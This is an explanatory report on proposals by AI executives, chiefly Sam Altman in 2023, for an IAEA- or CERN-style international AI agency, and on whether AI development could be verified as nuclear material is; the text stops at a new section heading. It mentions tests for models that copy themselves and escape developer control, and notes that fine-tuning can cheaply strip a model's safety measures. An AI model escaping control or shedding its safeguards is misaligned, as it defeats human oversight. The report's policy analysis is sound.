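# AI executives' calls for an IAEA or CERN for artificial intelligence

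## What the IAEA and CERN are

Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have said that the most powerful AI systems need an international institution, mostly proposing one modelled on either of two existing bodies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks whether civil nuclear programmes are contributing to weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued for a joint research effort like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states funds and governs together. The IAEA and CERN do different jobs, so "an IAEA for AI" and "a CERN for AI" are separate requests. Both institutions have narrower powers than their reputations suggest.

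### The IAEA

The IAEA's Statute (1956), its founding treaty, came into force on 29 July 1957. Eighteen states had to ratify it first, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission of 18 governments worked on the first budget, staffing and the choice of a headquarters.

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two tasks. One is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, which means helping states get reactors, isotopes and trained people. The other is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that help provided through the agency does not further any military purpose. The Statute ties the second task to the first. Inspectors check material and equipment that the agency has supplied or supervised, and check anything else only where states have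 asked them to, so a country that had neither sought help nor signed an agreement had no reason to expect an inspection.

The IAEA's wider reach came from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and requires every other member to sign a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" with the IAEA. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check nuclear material. Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency has the right and the duty to check all such material in the state's territory or under its control, solely to verify that none of it goes into weapons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had one by May 2023. About 100 of them also had a small quantities protocol, a lighter arrangement for countries with little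 or no nuclear material, so inspectors routinely visit far fewer than 182 countries.

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material. This right applies only to projects the agency supports and to arrangements in which the parties have requested safeguards, and only as far as inspectors need it to account for the material and check that the state is keeping its commitments. The agency consults the state before it designates inspectors, and the state may send its own officials with them, provided they don't slow the visit. The agency may also examine the design of a reactor and require the operator to keep and produce records.

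Most of the IAEA's safeguards work is bookkeeping. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes how staff in Vienna then combine the declarations, the inspection data and other information into a "safeguards conclusion" about each state. According to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the aim is to detect a diversion of nuclear material in good time and to deter others by the risk of early detection. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in the field, at over 1,380 facilities and locations, and drew conclusions for 175 states.

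Inspectors who only check a state's declaration can miss what the state left out. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member under inspection, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement available since 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared activity. By May 2023, 135 non-weapon states had ratified one, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

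The 2024 results show the difference. The agency confirmed for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared, Nuclear Engineering International reported. It could draw no conclusion about the three NPT members that still had no agreement in force.

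### When a state breaks the rules

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board is a committee of member states that runs the agency between the annual meetings of the full membership. The outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member from any region those ten leave out. The full membership elects another 22. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions.

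The Board calls on the offending state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of whatever the agency or its members supplied. The full membership may suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency cannot close a plant or fine a government. Harsher measures are up to the Security Council, where the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, each hold a veto.

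Iran is the current test of this system, which has not yet restored inspectors' access. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have been unable to visit the key facilities since. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that all field verification in Iran had stopped that February. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, and in October Grossi asked for immediate access at a Council meeting, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

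A month later the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the strikes, it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent (a bomb needs about 90 percent). The fate of that stockpile is unknown. Inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant in September, but nowhere else. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Tehran at the Board to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

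Iran is an extreme case, and the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Most states let inspectors in year after year. But the events in Iran show that once a government refuses inspections, the IAEA can only issue reports, hold votes and make appeals.

### The five weapon states

The IAEA's most awkward feature as a model for AI is its treatment of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The NPT does not require them to accept inspectors, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, points out. Each has instead signed a "voluntary offer" agreement, under which the government offers some civil facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The motive was largely commercial. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by the British nuclear regulator, ONR, the weapon states wanted to allay fears that inspections would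 put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

The resulting coverage is limited. For 2022, Hiroshima for Peace counted one power reactor and one enrichment plant under safeguards in China, three plants in France, one enrichment plant and two storage facilities in Britain, and one storage facility each in Russia and the United States. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in these countries. The arrangement does not cover weapons work.

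The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* notes that four more states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, have nuclear weapons outside the treaty framework. In India, Pakistan and Israel, the agency checks only the items named in specific agreements. The system therefore monitors countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons fairly well, but it does not police the weapons work of countries that have them. The companies building the most capable AI systems are concentrated in the United States, and China is their main rival. An AI agency that copied the nuclear arrangement exactly would exempt both countries.

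### Who pays for the inspectors

The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Verification takes €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operating part. The rest pays for administration and for work on nuclear power, medicine, food and safety. Members rejected a proposal to let the budget keep pace with inflation, and this cut €51 million from the two-year plan.

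IAEA members share its costs on a scale that follows the UN's, so the agency depends heavily on a few of them. The United States and China together are responsible for 45 percent, and both have increasingly paid late, John Carlson and John Tilemann wrote in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* in September 2026. Tilemann was chief of staff to two earlier heads of the agency, and he and Carlson call the delays "bullying behaviour". They say the inspectorate has about 800 people. They also report that Grossi warned in June 2026 that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The only penalty for not paying is that members lose their vote once their arrears reach two years' contributions.

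### CERN

CERN began with an interim council that European governments set up in February 1952 to plan a shared laboratory. Twelve states took part in the 1953 conference that approved its convention, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database. The convention opened for signature in Paris on 1 July 1953 and took effect on 29 September 1954, the day France and West Germany ratified it, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*.

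The second article of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars CERN from any involvement in work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These rules support each other, because scientists who do no military work have little to hide, and governments that expect every result to be published have less reason to argue over who gets it. However, no member has to share information if it considers that doing so would harm its security.

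A Council governs CERN. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, however much it pays. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, the budget and new programmes need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs the consent of every existing one. CERN now has 25 member states. Their contributions are based on national income and total 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays 20.4 percent, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0, Italy 9.6, Spain 7.0 and Estonia 0.17.

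That total is about three times the IAEA's regular budget, since building and running accelerators costs more than employing inspectors. Brazil, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and several others pay smaller sums as associate members. Neither the United States nor China is a member or associate member of CERN.

CERN's members can leave. Yugoslavia withdrew in 1962 and Spain in 1969, both for financial reasons, though Spain later rejoined. CERN makes decisions slowly. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Council asked CERN's management to prepare a decision on a larger accelerator and to seek political support and funding, with the aim of deciding by 2028 whether to build it.

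None of this gives CERN authority beyond its own facilities. Under its convention, CERN is to cooperate with national laboratories and avoid duplicating their work. If a non-member country built a bigger accelerator, CERN would have no right to inspect it or grounds to object.

### Checking other people's work, or doing it together

The IAEA checks work that other people do, while CERN does research itself on behalf of its members. An AI version of either could exist without the other. Inspectors could visit private companies' data centres without training a model, and a joint laboratory could train the best model in the world while companies outside it carried on as before. Combining the two would still not create a body with the power to forbid anyone to build an AI system.

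IAEA inspectors verify a promise made in a separate treaty, the NPT, in which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The comparison with the IAEA tends to hide the need for a similar promise about AI, and anyone who calls for an IAEA for AI still has to say what states or companies would promise.

Seven questions help to tell a plan that a government could act on from a comparison that merely sounds like one.

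1. Whom does it cover? A rule for every developer differs greatly from a rule for a few companies or countries.
2. Who belongs? Members make the decisions, and they may be states, companies or a handful of allies.
3. What may it inspect? Possible answers include documents, finished models, computing centres and staff.
4. What may it stop? Many bodies can report a problem and have no power to halt anything.
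5. How does it find cheating? Someone has to notice what a member has left out.
6. Who pays, and who hosts it? Large payers gain leverage, as the IAEA's late bills show.
7. What is the first step, and when? Both nuclear-era bodies had an interim commission or council at work before their treaties took effect.

| Question | IAEA | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Nearly all NPT states without recognised weapons; offered civil sites in the five weapon states; named items in India, Israel and Pakistan | Its own laboratories and programmes |
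| Who belongs? | 180 states (2025) | 25 states; new ones need unanimous consent |
| What may it inspect? | Nuclear material and the places that hold it; more under an Additional Protocol | Nothing outside |
| What may it stop? | Its own assistance and supplies; the rest is up to the Security Council | Only its own programmes |
| How does it find cheating? | Declarations compared with inspections and other information | It has no such task |
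| Who pays, and who hosts it? | Members, on a scale like the UN's; Vienna | Members, by national income; Geneva |
| What was the first step, and when? | Signature and a Preparatory Commission, October 1956; in force July 1957 | Interim council, February 1952; convention in force September 1954 |

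## Altman's May 2023 proposal for an IAEA-style agency

Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. The senators were friendly. PBS reported that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

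### What Altman and Marcus told the senators

OpenAI's formal request was mild and mostly domestic. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The last of his three suggestions was international. It was that policymakers should think about how to license AI worldwide, "including examining potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms and standard-setting". He did not mention the IAEA in this written statement.

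Altman went further when the senators questioned him. John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves and escape their developer's control. His third reform was audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

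When Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing line should fall, Altman said the easiest answer was a compute threshold, under which the rules would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. In a qualification central to the proposal, he told Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and not for what models could do in 2023.

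Marcus raised the idea of an international body in his opening statement, saying that the world may ultimately need something like CERN, "global, international and neutral", but working on AI safety instead of high-energy physics. Durbin, unsure what CERN was, described it as "the International Arbiter of nuclear research", though it is a physics laboratory. He then asked how an international body could get authority over companies everywhere, and Marcus said that was probably above his pay grade. Marcus had proposed an international agency for AI in *The Economist* and wanted the United States to take the lead in it. When Chris Coons later asked which existing organisation should convene the talks, Marcus mentioned the UN, UNESCO and the OECD but said he was not qualified to choose.

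Marcus argued that companies might go along because training a large model is expensive, and no developer would want to train a separate one for each of 190 countries with different rules. By "neutral", he fairly clearly meant outside any company's control. Elsewhere in his testimony, he complained that the big companies' plan came down to "trust us", and he wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release. His CERN would have given those scientists an institution to work in.

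Altman said the United States should lead and act first, but that "to be effective we do need something global". He admitted that this sounded naive, but cited a precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA." He then argued that the United States could set standards with which other countries would have to cooperate, because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and "the power the US has over these companies". This approach differs from that of the IAEA, which works by agreement, because it relies on American control over something every other country needs.

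Lindsey Graham then raised China, which he thought any world organisation would have to include to get this right. Altman conceded that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect. Peter Welch said he would have more confidence in an American agency than in international discussions. Altman thought the United States could do both, though the first danger of regulation he named was that it might slow American industry enough for China or somebody else to move ahead.

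Several senators doubted that any agency would work. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He could think of five failures for every regulatory success, and he named the IAEA among his examples. Josh Hawley expected companies to end up controlling any agency that regulated them, and preferred to let people sue. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI. No senator asked Altman what his international body would inspect.

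### "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days later Altman put the idea in writing with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a blog post of fewer than a thousand words, four sentences of which are about the agency. People who refer to OpenAI's call for an IAEA for AI usually mean those four sentences.

The three men were writing about superintelligence, which they described as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They did not define superintelligence more precisely, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out, and a regulator would need to know which systems the term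 covered.

They wrote that the leading developers need "some degree of coordination" so that superintelligence arrives safely and society has time to absorb it. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that "we could collectively agree" to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement.

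Either would have been a drastic step for OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company, and Altman had just assured the Senate that OpenAI's nonprofit parent would govern any AGI. A joint government project would have upset both arrangements, and the three men did not discuss who would own the results.

The yearly cap on growth in AI capability would require a unit of capability, a number and a rule for what a developer does on reaching the limit, and the essay gives none of these. The cap is also hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony. When Hawley asked about the open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on systems beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, Altman rejected a "calendar clock pause" in favour of audits and safety tests. A cap on growth per year is also a limit set by the calendar. Perhaps he saw no conflict, since the moratorium would have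 applied at once and the cap only at some later stage. The essay gives the cap only half a sentence, although it would have burdened a leading company more than anything else proposed there.

"We are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts," Altman and his co-authors wrote. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit deployment, and set security requirements.

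The essay calls for an agency like the IAEA, but an authority that decides how widely a company may release its product would go well beyond the IAEA, which cannot close a plant. It would be closer to a national nuclear regulator, which licenses power stations. Graham had made that comparison at the hearing, and Altman had agreed with him.

The list also lacks an explicit power to halt training, as every power on it concerns a system that already exists. Altman had told Hawley that he could imagine a model so worrying that OpenAI would not want to train it, let alone release it. The list ends in "etc.", so Altman and his co-authors may have meant to include such a power.

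They wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave them "some hope" that the idea could be put into practice. They did not spell out the reasoning, which is that training the largest models takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both are easier to notice than software. They also did not discuss whether inspectors could follow AI development this way.

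The proposal would limit the agency to reducing existential risk and leave other matters to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". This makes diplomatic sense, because governments that disagree completely about censorship might still agree that nobody should lose control of a superintelligence, and an agency that took positions on speech would probably lose many potential members. But the restriction would also leave to national governments nearly everything the senators had asked about, including the harms Hawley listed during the hearing: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections.

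Altman and his co-authors wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They wrote that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", while superintelligence would have "power beyond any technology yet created". On a plain reading, the proposal exempted everything on the market in May 2023, including OpenAI's own products.

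"Governance of superintelligence" called how to make a superintelligence safe "an open research question", so the agency's inspectors would have tested systems against standards that nobody yet knew how to write. The post also defended building the technology, arguing that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even that might not work.

### Companies, then countries, then an agency

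The essay also proposes two steps before an international agency is established. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then put the same requirements into effect.

The IAEA, by contrast, began with a treaty between governments. Starting with companies made some sense in 2023, because they had the models, the chips and most of the people who understood them, and a treaty can take years. But a company can drop a voluntary promise once it no longer finds it worth keeping.

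The company stage had already begun in a small way. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI spent more than six months testing it. Outside specialists looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI had invited these outsiders, and it alone decided whether to release the model. An agency like the one the essay describes would take over at least part of that decision, so a company seriously following this route would be expected to give outsiders steadily more say.

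The national stage is easier to check. Altman had asked Congress for licences, tests and audits for the most powerful models. If OpenAI was serious about this route, it should have supported legislators who proposed similar rules, in Washington or elsewhere. It had its first opportunity that spring, when the European Union was writing its AI Act, and OpenAI was trying to get the draft changed.

The essay did not commit OpenAI to anything. It said that companies "could" agree and countries "could" follow, and that an agency would "eventually" be needed. It gave no date and named no event that would trigger the move from one stage to the next.

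### The seven questions

Some of the seven questions get a reasonably clear answer from Altman's testimony or from the essay, and some get none.

| Question | Altman at the hearing, 16 May | The essay, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Any effort above a capability threshold (or, more simply, a compute threshold) | Any effort above such a threshold; current systems exempt |
| Who belongs? | The United States first; perhaps no world organisation | No answer |
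| What may it inspect? | Models, through required tests and independent audits | AI systems, through inspections, audits and tests |
| What may it stop? | Any licensed developer, by withdrawing its licence | Wide deployment and lax security; no explicit power over training |
| How does it find cheating? | No answer | Tracking of compute and energy |
| Who pays, and who hosts it? | No answer | No answer |
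| What is the first step, and when? | A US licensing agency; no date | Voluntary action by companies; no date |

The proposal's most serious omission is membership. It names no countries and does not specify whether China would belong, whether the United States would have a veto, or whether companies would vote alongside states. The agency's designers would have to settle these questions before almost anything else, because a government will not let inspectors into its most valuable companies until it knows who sends them and who reads their reports. Graham had raised the problem with Altman six days before the proposal appeared.

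The essay's answer on cheating is thin. Records of chips and electricity can reveal that a large data centre exists, but not necessarily what it is doing, and a state that wants to hide a project, as Iraq did, will not file the records. The essay seems to recognize this problem only in part. If stopping superintelligence would take a global surveillance regime, then an authority meant to cover "any effort" above a threshold faces much of the same difficulty, because it has to find the efforts before it can inspect them.

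This is perhaps no great failing in a blog post. They called the text their "initial thinking", and trying to settle every detail in May 2023 would have been foolish. But a government would have needed more. A minister who liked the idea that summer would have found a list of inspectors' powers and a rough idea of whom to inspect, and would have had to work out the rest.

### On tour, and after

Altman spent much of the next month abroad on a tour planned to include capitals and major cities on six continents. On 13 June he told an audience of at least 1,000 at Singapore Management University that he was travelling partly to get out of the Silicon Valley bubble and understand how AI looked elsewhere, according to the university. The National (2023) observed, when he visited Abu Dhabi after stops in Israel and Qatar, that he was also promoting a product.

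Altman returned to the nuclear comparison most prominently in Abu Dhabi on 6 June. "We talk about the IAEA as a model," he said, describing how the world had recognised a very dangerous technology and agreed on some guard rails, according to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), which carried the Associated Press report. He called his message "nuanced", because AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". The week before, he had signed a one-sentence statement by hundreds of researchers and executives that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

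In Abu Dhabi, Altman left out the essay's thresholds, audits and limits on deployment, and his term "guard rails" could mean nearly anything. He also said he hoped the region could play "a central role in a global conversation" about safe AI. The remark was polite to his hosts, who wanted such a role. Andrew Jackson, who ran an AI institute linked to G42, a firm with ties to the Emirates' national security adviser, had told the same audience: "We are a political powerhouse and we will be central to AI regulation globally." The AP reporter noted that G42 owned a calling app that the Emirati government had reportedly used for spying. Anyone who wants an international authority has to decide whether governments like the Emirates' get a vote, and Altman's remarks suggest that he was happy to include them.

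In February 2024, Altman repeated his call for an IAEA-like body by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. That May, on the *All-In* podcast, he said he would like an international agency to make sure that the most powerful systems go through reasonable safety testing. By then he was also voicing concern that regulators could do too much as well as too little. He suggested that the rules might apply only to models trained on computers costing ten billion dollars or more, or perhaps a hundred billion. This offhand suggestion put a rough figure on the "significant capability threshold", probably above the cost of any training computer in use at the time.

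The core of the idea, an international body to test only the very largest systems, remained a year later. These later statements did not include the yearly cap or the joint government project, the proposals that would have hurt AI companies.

### How officials answered

The warmest response came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who told reporters in New York on 12 June 2023 that he "would be favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the model because the IAEA is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and has some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Altman had recently joined a meeting of Guterres's senior managers to discuss AI.

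Guterres added that only member states, not he, could create such an agency. He said the people building AI were the first to call for regulation, but "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". He told reporters that norms agreed today would probably be out of date tomorrow, so he expected to rely mostly on codes of conduct that governments and companies would keep revising. He saw room for binding international law in a few places, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control. These plans fit poorly with his favourable comments about an IAEA-style agency, because its inspectors would need fairly stable obligations to check compliance with.

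At a Security Council debate in July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. He now named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. As a first step, he promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year. He launched it on 26 October, according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The board could not restrict deployment, but it was about as much as a Secretary-General could set up without a vote of the member states.

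Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea and wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation, according to SBS's *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog* (2023). He proposed a summit that autumn. In Washington, Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that some form of licensing would eventually be necessary. She said the United States had managed to talk with its adversaries about nuclear weapons and should probably consider doing the same about AI, which she expected to be "the most powerful weapons of the century", according to VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*.

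The officials' answers were friendly but committed them to very little. None of them offered to open their own country's companies to foreign inspectors, and OpenAI had not sent governments a draft that they would have had to accept or reject.

### Was it a way to avoid present rules?

Some critics saw the whole exercise as a diversion that let companies escape rules for the products they were already selling while politicians discussed a future superintelligence. People who had no quarrel with Altman raised similar worries. Montgomery told the senators that one peril was "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today", and Guterres warned that predictions of catastrophe must not distract from the harm that online lies and hatred were already doing to people.

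The essay gives this charge considerable support. Altman told Hawley at the hearing that AI's ability to manipulate and to spread disinformation was one of his "areas of greatest concern". Six days later he signed the essay, which described the risks of current systems as about the same as those of other internet technologies and added that society's likely ways of handling them "seem appropriate". Blumenthal had opened the hearing by saying that Congress failed on social media, so the comparison is unlikely to have reassured him. Altman's position on audits changed in a similar way. At the hearing he had called independent audits "very important" in an answer about the accuracy of existing models, but the essay treated them as a burden from which existing models should be free.

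But Altman also supported measures for current AI in his Senate testimony. He backed clear labels on generated images, published test results, a right for users to keep their data out of training, and clear responsibility for companies when their tools do harm. He and his co-authors wrote that the industry must also reduce the risks of today's technology. Marcus, who distrusted the industry's motives, told the committee that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent to anyone sitting next to him.

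Sincerity does not fully answer the charge, because a sincere fear can still serve a company's interests. A company loses nothing by accepting strict rules for a system that does not exist yet, and it benefits considerably if legislators treat its current products as harmless. Whether OpenAI was using the idea this way has to be judged from how it behaved when a legislature proposed binding rules for models it had already built, because its public statements from these weeks cannot settle the question.

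"Governance of superintelligence" opposed applying similar standards to technology far below its proposed capability threshold because doing so would "water down the focus" on more powerful systems. At the hearing, Altman put more weight on competition. He said rules should press hardest on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and should not burden start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers with costs that only a company of OpenAI's size could carry. Marcus had also warned that heavy rules that "keep out the little players" are a familiar way for large firms to capture their regulator.

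An exemption for small developers is a good answer to Marcus's warning, but its effect depends on the threshold. A threshold just below GPT-4 would have subjected OpenAI but not start-ups to inspection, while one far above it would also have exempted OpenAI until it built a stronger system. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave no figure, but their comments on the systems of the time placed the threshold above GPT-4.

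## Whether AI development could be inspected as nuclear material is

Inspectors need something measurable to enforce a threshold, and Altman and his co-authors suggested compute and energy. Specialists in arms control and computing have argued ever since about whether inspectors could track either one to monitor AI, as the IAEA tracks plutonium and uranium to monitor nuclear programs.

### What the IAEA counts

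The basic unit of nuclear accounting is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs depend on. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, so its threshold is higher, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium. These quantities allow for losses in processing.

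The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. Its estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency assumes that the state already has the plants it needs and has practised with substitute materials. It uses the estimates to decide how quickly it must detect a loss, so it has to watch plutonium metal much more closely than fresh reactor fuel.

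At each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they can measure. Where plants process powders or liquids, the two figures rarely match exactly, and a state could exploit that margin by removing a little material at a time. The IAEA also checks for forged records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material that a plant borrows from another site for an inspection. Seals, cameras and laboratory samples make these tricks harder.

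Nuclear inspection works because of the material it tracks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium. These have distinctive signatures, so a routine inspection can expose secret work from tiny traces. Inspectors also don't need to judge anyone's motives, because an operator who is missing 8 kilograms of material has to account for it.

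In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared the records of non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure and had caught every known attempt at a serious violation. Weaker earlier systems, including the IAEA's original checks, did fail, but every weapons programme they missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. The record includes only a few known attempts, and a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in it.

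### Why many specialists rejected the comparison

One early objection was that governments did not agree on the danger. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* less than three weeks after OpenAI's essay, Stewart (2023) wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. States had built nuclear safeguards in response to a threat they agreed on, and he thought they would need a similar consensus before acting together on AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the bombings of 1945 had made the nuclear danger plain to everyone. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will sign a treaty soon, but it has no bearing on whether inspectors could enforce one.

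Afina and Lewis objected to the inspections themselves, arguing that AI is general-purpose software and would be difficult or impossible to contain because it is intangible, especially as open-source models spread. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI posed an existential risk. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products in stages, and an international body to gather evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

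In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin* a year later, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argued that peaceful and military uses can be separated for nuclear technology but not for AI. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this separation. But an AI system that helps scientists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

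*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for reactors or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. An inspector can tell the difference by measuring the uranium that comes out. But a finished AI model is the same file whether a chemist or a terrorist uses it next, so inspecting the file would not reveal which use to expect.

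Copying is a harder problem. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and once a developer has released them openly, little can stop them from spreading. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety measures by "fine-tuning" it, that is, training it a little further on new data. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing from the accounts as it would if plutonium were stolen. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to catch a dangerous model before or during training.

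Klyman and Piliero also stress that private companies lead AI development. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two, so governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how. This objection is weaker than it appears, because companies also run many nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them through agreements with states. A government could likewise pass a law opening its AI companies to inspectors, if it were willing to confront a rich industry that might resist.

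The strongest objection concerns what counts as harm. Treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

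Advocates of inspection accept much of this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that inspectors might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scored below a given mark on a test, without anyone knowing whether the rule dealt with the danger. Inspectors can use the amount of computing power to choose which models to examine more closely, but somebody would still have to decide what makes a model unacceptable.

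### Chips can be counted

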